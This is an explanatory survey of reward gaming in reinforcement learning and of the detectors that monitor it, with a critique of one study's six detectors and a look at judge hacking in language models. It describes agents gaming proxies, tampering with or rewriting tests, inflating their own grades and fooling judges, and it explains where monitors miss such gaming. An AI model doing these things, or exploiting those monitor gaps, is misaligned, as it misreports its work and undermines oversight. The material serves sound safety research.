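# Detecting Reward Gaming During Reinforcement Learning: Kinds of Detector and How Their Accuracy Is Measured

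## What is reward gaming, and what can a monitor observe?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a code repository, and receives numerical scores, called rewards, for its behavior. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Reward gaming is obtaining high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming, though they differ on what those terms cover.

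A detector is a procedure that turns a record of the agent's behaviour into a score, or a yes-or-no flag, for reward gaming. A monitor is one detector, or several combined, that runs during training. The timing matters because the learning algorithm reinforces behaviour that earns reward, so a rewarded exploit, even one found by chance, will recur more and more often.

### The training loop and the boat that never finished

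Training runs in a loop. The agent receives an observation of the environment's current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number. The loop repeats until the episode ends, either because the game is over or because time has run out. The record of observations, actions and rewards from one episode is its trajectory.

The agent chooses actions using a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy, J(π), is its average return. Learning algorithms all tend to move towards policies with higher J.

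The designer can express what they want in this loop only through the reward function. Usually the designer cannot measure what they want directly, or it isn't practical to do so millions of times, so they reward a measurable quantity that tends to correlate with it, called the proxy reward. What the designer wants is called the true objective, and there may or may not be a separate way to measure it.

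The standard illustration is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

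Judged by its reward alone, this agent was excellent. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who had gathered around 60 such cases, point out in *Specification gaming* that it was also excellent for someone who only wants to test learning algorithms, since it found a clever way to do exactly what was rewarded. In their second example, the designer wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. They compare this with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, and which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Both solutions were unexpected, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell the good kind from the bad. A detector therefore needs something from outside the training loop, which can be a measurement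 of what the designer wanted or at least an assumption about what honest behaviour looks like.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Let R₁ be the proxy and R₂ the true reward, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the value of a policy under each. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

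J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

That is, switching from π to π′ raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the reward function gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. A policy of cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. A policy of cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. An algorithm that switches the robot from the second policy to the first raises the proxy return but halves the true return.

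Leaving things out of the reward is not always dangerous. If the reward function rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, none of the robot's eight possible cleaning plans gets more proxy reward than another but less true reward. But changing the true value of a single room can make a safe proxy hackable. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for every room, while the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom now gets more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1) but less true reward (2.5 against 3).

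Most of this safety disappears when policies can choose their actions by chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only in two trivial cases: one of the two reward functions is constant, or both rank every policy in the same order. For example, the proxy that pays the robot for cleaning the attic and bedroom seems safe. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen nine times out of ten, and otherwise just the kitchen, has an expected proxy return of 0.9 and an expected true return of 1.9. A robot that always cleans just the attic has a return of 1 on both. The attic robot therefore scores higher on the proxy but much lower on the true reward.

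So nearly every proxy in practical use is hackable in this sense. The definition is useful as a warning but is a poor way to detect reward gaming, because it concerns pairs of policies that could exist and doesn't determine whether a particular agent has done anything wrong.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the condition too restrictive and propose a definition closer to something a monitor could check. They use a base policy to represent ordinary behaviour before optimisation, such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In a traffic simulator, average speed qualifies as a proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated under normal driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns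 less true reward than the base policy.

This definition requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward, which rules out cases such as an agent trained on the exact negative of the true reward. That agent would do terribly, but it would be odd to say that it had hacked a proxy. The definition also requires the agent to do worse than the base policy, so merely mediocre results do not count. One drawback is that somebody has to measure the true reward. Another is that the definition applies to a policy's average performance, so an agent that cheats on a tenth of its tasks and honestly improves on the others can still score above the base policy and not count as reward hacking.

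### The path from the world to the reward

Definitions of this kind treat the reward as a mathematical function that the agent cannot touch. In a working system it is a chain of equipment and software, and the agent may be able to reach parts of it:

world → sensor → reward computation → delivered reward → agent

A sensor turns the state of the world, s, into an observation, o = O(s). A program, the implemented reward function, computes a reward R(o). A channel delivers a number r to the agent, which should equal R(o). Because it may not, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, add a function d that maps the reward as it should be to the reward the agent observes. In a sound system, d returns its input unchanged. If the agent has altered its reward sensor to always report 1, d returns 1 for every input.

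In proxy optimisation, the agent brings about states that score well but serve the true objective badly, without altering the sensor, the program or the channel. For example, the CoastRunners boat really did knock down the targets, and the game counted them correctly.

Reward tampering is changing the process that computes or delivers the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds. Reward-function tampering changes the program that computes the reward, its output or the human feedback that trains it. The paper cites a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score. Input tampering corrupts the information the program receives. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving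 car discovers a GPS fault that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

They model input tampering in a small grid world. The agent earns reward for diamonds it sees in a goal area and loses reward for rocks. Certain squares let it add a fake diamond or a fake rock to its field of view. The most rewarding plan is to fill the view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area. Since the view also changes when the agent simply turns its camera, they count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation between world and observation outside its intended range. The definition therefore depends on the designer's intention as well as on the mechanism.

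In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can tamper and doing so increases its observed reward. In the 2021 revision of the paper, they judged that most agents of the time lacked the capability for serious tampering. A coding agent with write access to its own tests has that capability.

Wireheading is an agent's control of its own reward signal or of its perception of that signal. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate themselves and forgot to eat. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, formalised the idea with the delusion box, any mechanism by which an agent can rewrite its inputs before they reach it. Each action consists of an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box. The box applies the program to the observation the world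 produces and passes the result to the agent. Because the reward is part of the observation, a reward-maximising agent can program the box to always report the maximum reward of 1.

Ring and Orseau also show that the agent switches to the box, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box's existence, where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. This threshold is 50 percent for an agent that expects a reward of 0, about 67 percent for one that expects 0.5, and about 91 percent for one that expects 0.9. Agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs use the box too. Of the four kinds of agent they consider, only one built to seek knowledge does not settle into using the box, since the box would cut it off from the knowledge it seeks. These arguments concern idealised agents that no computer could run, so they establish an incentive but give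 little indication of how often real agents will act on it.

Authors disagree about the border between wireheading and tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that others use "wireheading" for tampering with the reward program or its output. They class Ring and Orseau's delusion box as input tampering, which puts it in a different category from the rat's electrode. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, apply "wireheading" to any manipulation of the measurement process, whether it affects how the system computes the reward or what it observes, and treat it as a subset of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues question the separation of tampering from ordinary gaming. If the description of the state includes the effects of tampering, a reward function could penalise all of it, and failing to do so is another omission by the designer.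 Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had likewise put sensory errors and software bugs into a single model. In that model, an agent may come to prefer states in which a faulty sensor reads high, even if the agent did not break the sensor.

Africa and Ting's own experiment doesn't fit neatly into any of these classifications. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. When Llama wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles in this condition, its reward rose to about 0.95, while the quality of the summaries, measured by their overlap with reference texts, stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, both figures were around 0.20. The incentive caused only part of the inflation, since models whose grades had no effect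 on their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. The experimenters had given the model control of the reward, and it learned during training to use that control. This is wireheading by Africa and Ting's definition, even though the model didn't break into the process that computes the reward, which ran as designed.

### Three hard cases

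A simulated robot in training to walk discovered that it could hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues class this as exploiting a simulator bug. The robot did cover the distance in the simulation, and nothing in their account suggests that the sensor or the reward program malfunctioned. This is proxy optimisation, because the reward used movement as a proxy for walking and faulty physics let the robot move without walking. The Super Mario bug is different because it gives access from within the game to the memory that holds the score. To classify what an agent did when it exploited a bug, one therefore has to know which part of the path the bug gave it access to.

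Researchers disagree more sharply about how to classify an agent that blocks a camera's view. In an experiment on learning from human judgements, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the human evaluator to be grasping the object, although the camera worked perfectly. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent puts a picture in front of a camera. They classify this as input tampering because it changes how the camera's output relates to the features that matter for the task, even though its relation to the full state of the world is unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the hovering hand to inaccurate human feedback, while Africa and Ting cite it as reward hacking, in contrast to wireheading. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues,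 2026) puts "camera-angle hacks" in the same class as reward tampering and the rewriting of tests. All of them have the facts right but use different criteria to classify them. A monitor that checked only the software would find nothing, because no file or signal has changed, but a second camera would show whether the hand was holding the object.

Coding agents often earn their reward from unit tests, short programs that check whether the agent's code gives the right outputs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark in which an agent can easily cheat, for example by hardcoding the test cases or editing the test files, and it classifies both as reward hacking. The two act at different points on the reward path. Hardcoding is proxy optimisation, because the program recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers but leaves the tests intact. Rewriting the tests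 so that they always pass is a clear case of tampering, because it changes how the reward is computed.

An edit to the test files may not be reward gaming. If the training system scores the work with a clean copy of the tests, the edit earns nothing, so it is attempted tampering without the high reward that gaming requires. Some tasks also call for correcting a faulty test, which is normal engineering work. A log of the edit shows only that the file changed, so judging whether the change was gaming requires knowledge of the task.

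### One study, two versions, six categories

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to cover the full range of reward gaming with six detectors, one for each category. They collected 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. The environments included Atari games, simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine, simple navigation grids, and three that they built to provoke particular kinds of gaming: Proxy Trap, Tampering Test and Alignment Challenge.

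They posted that version on 8 July 2025 and replaced it on 4 January 2026 with a revision titled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The paper appeared under that title in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, as Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), with the first two names in reverse order. The published version adds language-model experiments and a new method, the Evaluator Stress Test, which changes features that ought not to affect a score and checks whether the score moves. Most of the original reinforcement-learning work is now in the appendices, where the six categories and their detectors keep their definitions. The 2026 abstract attributes the headline reinforcement-learning results to the stress test, although the 2025 abstract attributed the same figures to the six detectors.

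The table gives the six categories in the study's terms. Its last column places each on the reward path.

| Category | Meaning in the study | Examples in the study | Place on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Meets the letter of the reward and violates its intent | Boat circling for checkpoints; pausing Tetris to avoid losing | World; reward machinery intact |
| Reward tampering | Manipulates the reward signal or its computation | Modifying the reward code; exploiting bugs in it | Reward computation or delivery |
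| Proxy optimisation | Optimises a metric poorly correlated with the true objective | Click-through rate over user satisfaction; speed over safety | World; reward machinery intact |
| Objective misalignment | Deviates systematically from intended behaviour | Inefficient routes; ignoring a game's objectives | None in particular |
| Exploitation patterns | Exploits bugs or edge cases in the environment | Physics glitches; boundary conditions | World, usually a simulator |
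| Wireheading | Attempts to modify its own reward processing or perception | Changing the reward signal directly; manipulating a robot's sensors | Sensor or delivery |

Shihab and colleagues took their categories from earlier work and set out to give each one a measurable test. Several of the categories are not clearly distinct. The circling boat is their example of specification gaming, but it would serve equally well as an example of proxy optimisation, since points correlated poorly with finishing the race. "Modifying the reward code" in one row is hard to separate from "changing the reward signal directly" in another. Objective misalignment may not be gaming at all, because an agent that takes a roundabout route often earns less reward for it, and is then just a weak agent. The cases in that row are grouped by a symptom, odd behaviour, while tampering is defined by a mechanism.

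The term "specification gaming" has both a narrow and a broad meaning. Shihab and colleagues use it for one of six categories, but elsewhere in the same paper they use it for reward hacking in general. Krakovna and colleagues use it for the whole field, including tampering. A claim to detect specification gaming can therefore refer to a single row of the table or to all of it.

### What a monitor has to work with

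A monitor never observes gaming as such. It has records, and each record covers a different stretch of the path.

Rewards are the easiest signal to collect, because training already produces them. A sudden jump or a score that should be impossible may point to a bug or to tampering. But a steady rise in reward could come from a boat that is learning to race or from one that is learning to circle. If the agent has tampered with its reward successfully, it has also falsified the record that the monitor reads.

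An agent's actions and the states they lead to contain more information than its reward alone. The trajectory of the CoastRunners boat shows it circling in a lagoon, and anyone who knows what a race is will see that it isn't racing. A program without that knowledge can only detect that the behaviour is repetitive or unusual, and legitimate play can also be unusual, as AlphaGo's Move 37 was.

An independent measure of success addresses the question most directly. For the boat, it could be the finishing position, and for a coding agent, the results of tests the agent has never seen. Shihab and colleagues used measures of game completion for the Atari games and energy efficiency for the MuJoCo bodies. Such measures are scarce, because a designer who had an accurate and easily obtained measure of the true objective would normally have made it the reward. The measure must also be truly independent,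 since one that relies on the same camera as the reward will also score the hovering hand as a success.

System logs record which files changed, which processes ran, and whether the reward program is still the one the designer installed. Editing a test file leaves a trace in these logs, but the behavior of the boat, the sliding robot and the hovering hand does not.

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning as they work, and a model that is about to rewrite a test may explicitly write out that plan. The agents in the Atari and MuJoCo experiments produce no text. Written reasoning also isn't necessarily an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Wang and colleagues list fabricated reasoning among the forms of reward hacking in language models.

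Internal activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Every agent built on such a network has them, including agents that write no text, but only someone with access to the network itself can read them. Activations mean little on their own, so a detector that uses them typically has to learn from examples which patterns accompany gaming, and someone must first label the episodes in which gaming occurred.

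## How can a monitor tell that reward and the true objective have come apart?

The most direct way to catch reward gaming is to measure the true objective separately and check whether it still moves with the reward. Two of the six detectors in the study by Shihab and colleagues do this. One tracks the ratio of the proxy reward to a score for the true objective, and the other tracks the correlation between them. These detectors target specification gaming and proxy optimisation, which together made up about 71 percent of the gaming that experts found in 2,156 labelled episodes.

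### The ratio of proxy reward to true reward

In normal behaviour, the reward and the score for the true objective should stay roughly proportional. Suppose a racing boat usually earns 50 points for each tenth of the course it completes. A boat that earns 500 points per tenth must be getting most of those points from something other than racing.

The specification-gaming detector computes the ratio of proxy reward to true reward in episodes of normal behaviour and takes the median as its baseline. During training, it recomputes the ratio over sliding windows that are a tenth of the episode's length, with a minimum of 10 timesteps. It flags the episode if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current ratio and the baseline is above 0.3.

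This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a distribution P and a baseline Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln [P(i)/Q(i)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes i. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as P gives more weight to outcomes that are rare under Q. The trouble is that the baseline in the study is a median, which is a single number, and the formula needs distributions. Shihab and colleagues do not explain how they get from one to the other.

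One possible reading is to sort the windows into two bins, those with a ratio above the baseline median and those with a ratio below it. Half of the normal windows fall into each bin, because that is what a median means, so Q is (0.5, 0.5). If 85 percent of the windows in a new episode fall into the upper bin, the divergence is

0.85 ln (0.85/0.5) + 0.15 ln (0.15/0.5) ≈ 0.45 − 0.18 = 0.27,

and the episode passes. With 90 percent in the upper bin it is about 0.37, and the detector flags the episode. The dividing line is at about 87 percent.

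These figures use natural logarithms, but Shihab and colleagues don't specify a base. In base 2, the 85 percent episode has a divergence of 0.39, so the detector flags it too, and the dividing line drops to about 81 percent. Anyone rebuilding the detector from the paper would have to guess both the bins and the base, and some of the results would depend on those guesses.

The two-bin version also ignores how far each window's ratio is from the median and whether the ratios have risen or fallen. A window whose ratio is just above the median counts the same as one whose ratio is a hundred times higher. If 90 percent of the windows fall into the lower bin, because the agent is now achieving more of the true objective per point, the divergence is again 0.37. Finer bins would register the size of the change, but if a bin was empty in the baseline and a single new window falls into it, the divergence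 is infinite unless the programmer first gives every bin a small minimum probability.

The ratio of proxy score to true score is undefined when the true score is zero, as it is in the worst cases of gaming. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a five-by-five grid in which a robot can either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a cheap sensor's count of cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covers dirt had a final proxy score of 24.0 and a true score of 0, so its ratio is undefined. An honest policy scored 23.9 and 3.6, a ratio of about 6.6. A robot that stands still has a proxy score of 20, because 20 of the cells look clean from the start, but its true score is also 0, so the ratio can't distinguish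 gaming from inactivity. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids dividing by zero, but the size of the ratio then depends on the constant chosen.

The same problem affects the study's own example of a success. An agent playing Breakout, an Atari game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, tunnelled through the wall and left the ball bouncing at the top. According to Shihab and colleagues, the agent kept gaining points while making zero progress towards completing the level, and the divergence passed 0.3 at episode 340. They don't explain how they computed the divergence, which is a ratio, when progress was zero. It is also unclear how the agent could gain points without making progress, since Breakout awards points only for removing bricks, which is also how a player completes the level.

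### The correlation between the two scores

The proxy-optimisation detector ignores the size of the scores and checks only whether they rise and fall together. Over sliding windows of 50 timesteps, it computes Pearson's correlation coefficient between the proxy readings x and the true readings y:

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²].

The correlation is 1 if the readings lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. The monitor estimates the expected correlation from the first phase of training, using a form of regression that limits the influence of outliers. It later flags any correlation more than 0.5 below that estimate.

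For example, suppose the proxy readings are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the true readings are 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. Their correlation is 8/10, or 0.8. Suppose this is also the expected value. Later in training, the proxy readings are the same, but the true readings are 3, 2, 5, 1, 4. The correlation is now 0.1, which is 0.7 below the expected value, so the detector raises an alarm.

Dividing each of the original true readings by ten leaves the correlation at 0.8, even though the agent now achieves a tenth of what it did before. Subtracting the same amount from every reading also leaves the correlation unchanged. The ratio detector would register the division, because the ratio rises tenfold, so there is good reason to run the two detectors together.

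Experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) suggest that this weakness matters in practice. The experiments trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, COVID policy and insulin dosing and in the Atari game Riverraid. In five of the nine cases, the true reward dropped as the agents became more capable. One agent controlled a car merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed, and the larger models learned to stop the car on the ramp. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down for it, so average speed rose, but the passengers in the stopped car could not reach their destination.

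Pan and colleagues then measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each agent, using one saved copy from the first 1 percent of training and another from the point of highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was lower in the later copy but still high. Among the environments they tested, only the merging task with average speed as its proxy had a negative correlation. The correlation can stay high during gaming because it compares an agent's better results with its worse ones. If gaming lowers all the true scores together, the better results can still go with the higher proxy scores. The same explanation applies to a window of 50 timesteps, although the figures don't carry over exactly because Pan and colleagues correlated totals across whole runs.

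Detectors can also miss slow changes. In RecSim-Lite, a simulated recommendation system, an agent gradually shifted towards clickbait. The experts recognised this as manipulation, but neither detector fired, because the correlation had fallen only to 0.76 and the divergence was only 0.24. Even if the correlation had started at a perfect 1, it would have fallen by just 0.24, too little to trigger its detector. Oddly, the reported divergence is the same number. This may be a coincidence, or Shihab and colleagues may have calculated the divergence here as one minus the correlation, which would not be a Kullback-Leibler divergence. Of 50 gaming episodes that their detectors had missed, they attributed 38 percent to subtle gaming with a divergence below 0.3 and 22 percent to gradual drift.

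When the true score is flat, the correlation is undefined, because every yᵢ − ȳ is zero and so is the denominator. This happens with Osei's rug-throwing robot, whose true score is 0 at every step. When the true score is almost flat, the correlation is defined but can be misleading. Suppose the robot delivers all four units of dirt in an episode of 40 steps. The sensor's count goes up when the robot picks dirt up, but the true reward comes only when the dirt reaches the bin, some steps later. The gains never fall on the same step, so the correlation between them is −0.11, even though the robot did everything right. Comparing totals for whole episodes would avoid this but delay the alarm.

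A low correlation can simply mean that the agent is bad at its task. Of the 50 false alarms that Shihab and colleagues examined, 18 percent came from weak agents that weren't exploiting anything.

### Judges and human readers

Developers often train a language model against a judge, a second model that scores its answers, because people can't read every answer. The judge's score is then the proxy, and human preference is the true objective. Shihab and colleagues tested their correlation detector in this setting. They trained models to write short summaries using direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the answer the judge preferred in each pair. They then compared the judge's scores with human ratings at ten checkpoints from the training.

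With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the detector flagged the run at the fourth. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.58, and the detector flagged the run at the third.

These alarms came from a different rule, which set the threshold for language models at the average change in correlation plus two standard deviations. They corresponded to drops of 0.15 and 0.12 from the calibration baseline. The reinforcement-learning detector requires a drop of 0.5, so it would never have fired in the GPT-4 run, where the entire fall was 0.23. Shihab and colleagues say that correlation tracking transfers between the two fields "without modification", but although the idea transferred, the threshold had to change.

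Both alarms also occur during checkpoints 1 to 5, although the paper's published protocol reserves those checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them. Two or three earlier checkpoints are also very little data for estimating a standard deviation.

It is also unclear how many human ratings each correlation rests on. The study had 300 labelled pairs of summaries, spread over eight combinations of model size, training method and judge, with ten checkpoints each. An even spread would leave fewer than four pairs per checkpoint. Even if all 300 pairs came from one run, each checkpoint would have only 30. The standard error of a correlation r from n pairs is roughly (1 − r²)/√n, so with 30 pairs per checkpoint, a drop from 0.84 to 0.69 would have a standard error of about 0.11, not much less than the drop. A hundred ratings per checkpoint would reduce the error to about 0.06. Unless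 the study used more ratings than it describes, the fall over all ten checkpoints is believable, but the exact checkpoint at which the alarm is raised is unreliable.

The monitor correlates a judge's scores with human ratings, so a team using it would have to keep paying people to rate answers. This contradicts the paper's claim that the monitor needs no human labels after calibration, apart from optional audits. The monitor gave warning a median of three checkpoints before people began to prefer the trained model's answers less than half the time, which could be a valuable head start.

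Human ratings give the correlation tracker an advantage over tests that reformat an answer to see whether its score changes. Reformatting a confident falsehood doesn't lower its score, but a human rater who recognises the falsehood will mark it down. The tracker caught 67 to 71 percent of cases in tests on invented facts, flattery and fabricated citations. Shihab and colleagues don't explain how they used a correlation, which describes a set of answers, to identify individual ones.

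### Why not train on the true objective?

Both detectors need a score for the true objective during training, but a designer who has that score could use it as the reward.

This objection is strong against the study's own reinforcement-learning experiments. In a game or a physics simulator, a program can calculate the true score along with the proxy. Computing a correlation over 50 timesteps even requires the true reward at every step, which is all a reward function has to supply. Results from Laidlaw and colleagues suggest what a designer would lose by keeping the proxy. In their traffic simulator, ordinary driving had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands), an agent trained on average speed had −57.38, and an agent trained on the true reward had −0.93. Their best method of restraining the speed-trained agent reached −1.15. The gap between the best restrained agent and the one trained on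 the true reward was much larger in a pandemic simulator, where they scored −10.24 and −2.65.

A measure can be good enough for checking an agent and still be unusable as a reward, often because it takes too much work to apply. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) gives the examples of an answer's helpfulness and factual accuracy, which people can judge only by careful checking. OpenAI therefore trained a reward model to predict human preferences, used its predictions as the proxy, and tracked the true objective separately. In its work on tasks such as summarisation, the true objective typically began to decline once reinforcement learning had moved the model about 10 nats from its starting point (a nat is the unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence when the logarithm is natural).

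Other measures are available too rarely or too late. A subscription service might want to reward recommendations that keep customers satisfied for years, but it can't wait years for each training update. Pan and colleagues note that in traffic control or pandemic response the true reward may be observable only occasionally, or never. Even a true reward that is available immediately can be hard to learn from. Osei's robot can cover dirt with a single action, but a delivery takes a long sequence of moves that random exploration rarely produces. Osei penalised the robot for covering or abandoning dirt and also trained it on 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning. In this grid, covering and abandoning dirt account for the whole gap between proxy and true reward. In an earlier version, the program overwrote the demonstrations partway through training, and the robot's true performance fell back towards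 that of the original reward-gaming policy. With the demonstrations protected, the final policy covered no dirt, but it delivered only two of the four units.

Some measures are accurate only while nothing optimises against them. In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as a stand-in for the true objective. They did not train on the larger one because they found that a model could hack it too with enough optimisation. It was still useful as a check, because unrestrained training on the small reward model lowered the larger one's score from 16.37 to 9.16.

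In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used checks on a sample to compare reward with correctness while training models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a fixed judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Every 5 to 10 training steps, Wang tested the models on 200 other problems with known answers. With a judge of 3 billion parameters, the share of the smaller model's answers accepted by the judge rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the share that were correct fell from 0.33 to 0.25. With the smallest judge, practically all of that model's answers were accepted by the end of training, but only 2 percent were correct. The accepted errors could be hard to spot, as in one solution where every step was right until the last, when the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

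Wang's results also show how such checks can mislead. With 200 problems, the standard error is over 3 percentage points, so the checks can't detect small gains and losses. A rise in accuracy also may not reflect real learning. Accuracy on the training problems, measured on randomly sampled answers, rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and judge. In the four combinations that Wang examined further, most of the rise came from the model more often giving the answer it already rated most probable, and Wang detected no improvement in how often that answer was right.

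Wang also trained both models on the correct answers, as the objection recommends. The larger model gained 5.4 percentage points, while the smaller one gained 2.2, too little to distinguish from no gain. So when the smaller model's accuracy stayed flat under a judge, the judge was not necessarily the cause. A fall in accuracy while the judge accepts more and more answers is much better evidence of gaming.

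For tasks without reference answers, a stronger judge can serve as the check. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every model trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter judge eventually earned very high scores from it. The models' scores from a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell as training went on, and they fell furthest for models whose training judge did not reason before scoring. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the usual training dashboard shows the reward and the model's divergence from its starting point, neither of which reveals this decline. Teams often skip the separate evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint.

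The reply to the objection is sound, but it defends a slightly different detector from the one in the reinforcement-learning study. That detector needs a measurement at each of 50 consecutive timesteps, which a team can't supply if it can take measurements only for 200 answers every ten steps, or once at the end of an episode. The team can still compare averages between checkpoints, or compute correlations across many answers or episodes. It can also use the same sort of feedback to improve the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes this approach and proves that the repaired proxy is not hackable as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

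### Choosing what to measure

The true objective is obvious in a boat race, but in many other tasks people have to choose it. Shihab and colleagues describe how they did this in the 2025 version of their study. Three reinforcement-learning researchers and two industry practitioners separately proposed definitions for each environment in structured interviews. They then took part in three rounds of a modified Delphi process, in which experts try to reach agreement by rating proposals, giving their reasons and rating again. A definition needed a relevance rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 from at least 80 percent of the experts (four of the five) and a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, above 0.7. For the simulated applications, the experts also played users, developers and business stakeholders to look for conflicts between those groups. The 2026 version does not describe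 this process.

The 2026 version tests how much the exact formulas matter by varying the weights in the true score. For Atari games, it varies the weight on completing the task between 0.5 and 0.9. For the simulated bodies in MuJoCo, it varies the weight on distance between 0.4 and 0.8. It describes this as a variation of 20 percent, though if the original weights are in the middle of those ranges, it is closer to 30 percent. The estimated frequency of gaming changed by at most 3.2 percent.

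This is reassuring about the weights but not about the choice of quantities being weighted. If a formula leaves out something important, changing the other weights won't correct the omission. Readers can't easily check for omissions, because the appendix the paper cites for the formulas covers the comparison methods instead. The quantities may also overlap with the proxy. The standard MuJoCo rewards increase with forward movement, so a true score that includes distance will correlate with them partly by construction.

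Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework requires well-defined true objectives and applies less well where people disagree about them. Asking people directly doesn't fully solve this, because human preferences can also fail to measure what matters, as OpenAI points out. In that case, the monitor is comparing one proxy with another, and if both leave out the same thing, they can agree perfectly while the agent does harm.

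## Can unusual behaviour reveal gaming when the true objective cannot be measured?

When nobody can measure the true objective during training, a monitor can still check whether the agent is behaving unusually, an approach called anomaly detection. The designer fits a statistical model to examples of acceptable behaviour, and the monitor flags any later behaviour that is improbable under that model. The method works to the extent that gaming looks different from normal behaviour and other behaviour rarely does.

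### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues turned to anomaly detection in 2022 because gaming in their simulations tended to appear abruptly. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest at least a hundred times the size of the smallest. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it dropped sharply at a particular network size, when the agent switched to a different strategy. In one case, the larger network stopped the car on the highway ramp, while smaller networks had learned to merge. In the COVID simulation, where the proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions, the larger network imposed strict rules before hospitals showed signs of an outbreak. A developer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have had little warning of either change.

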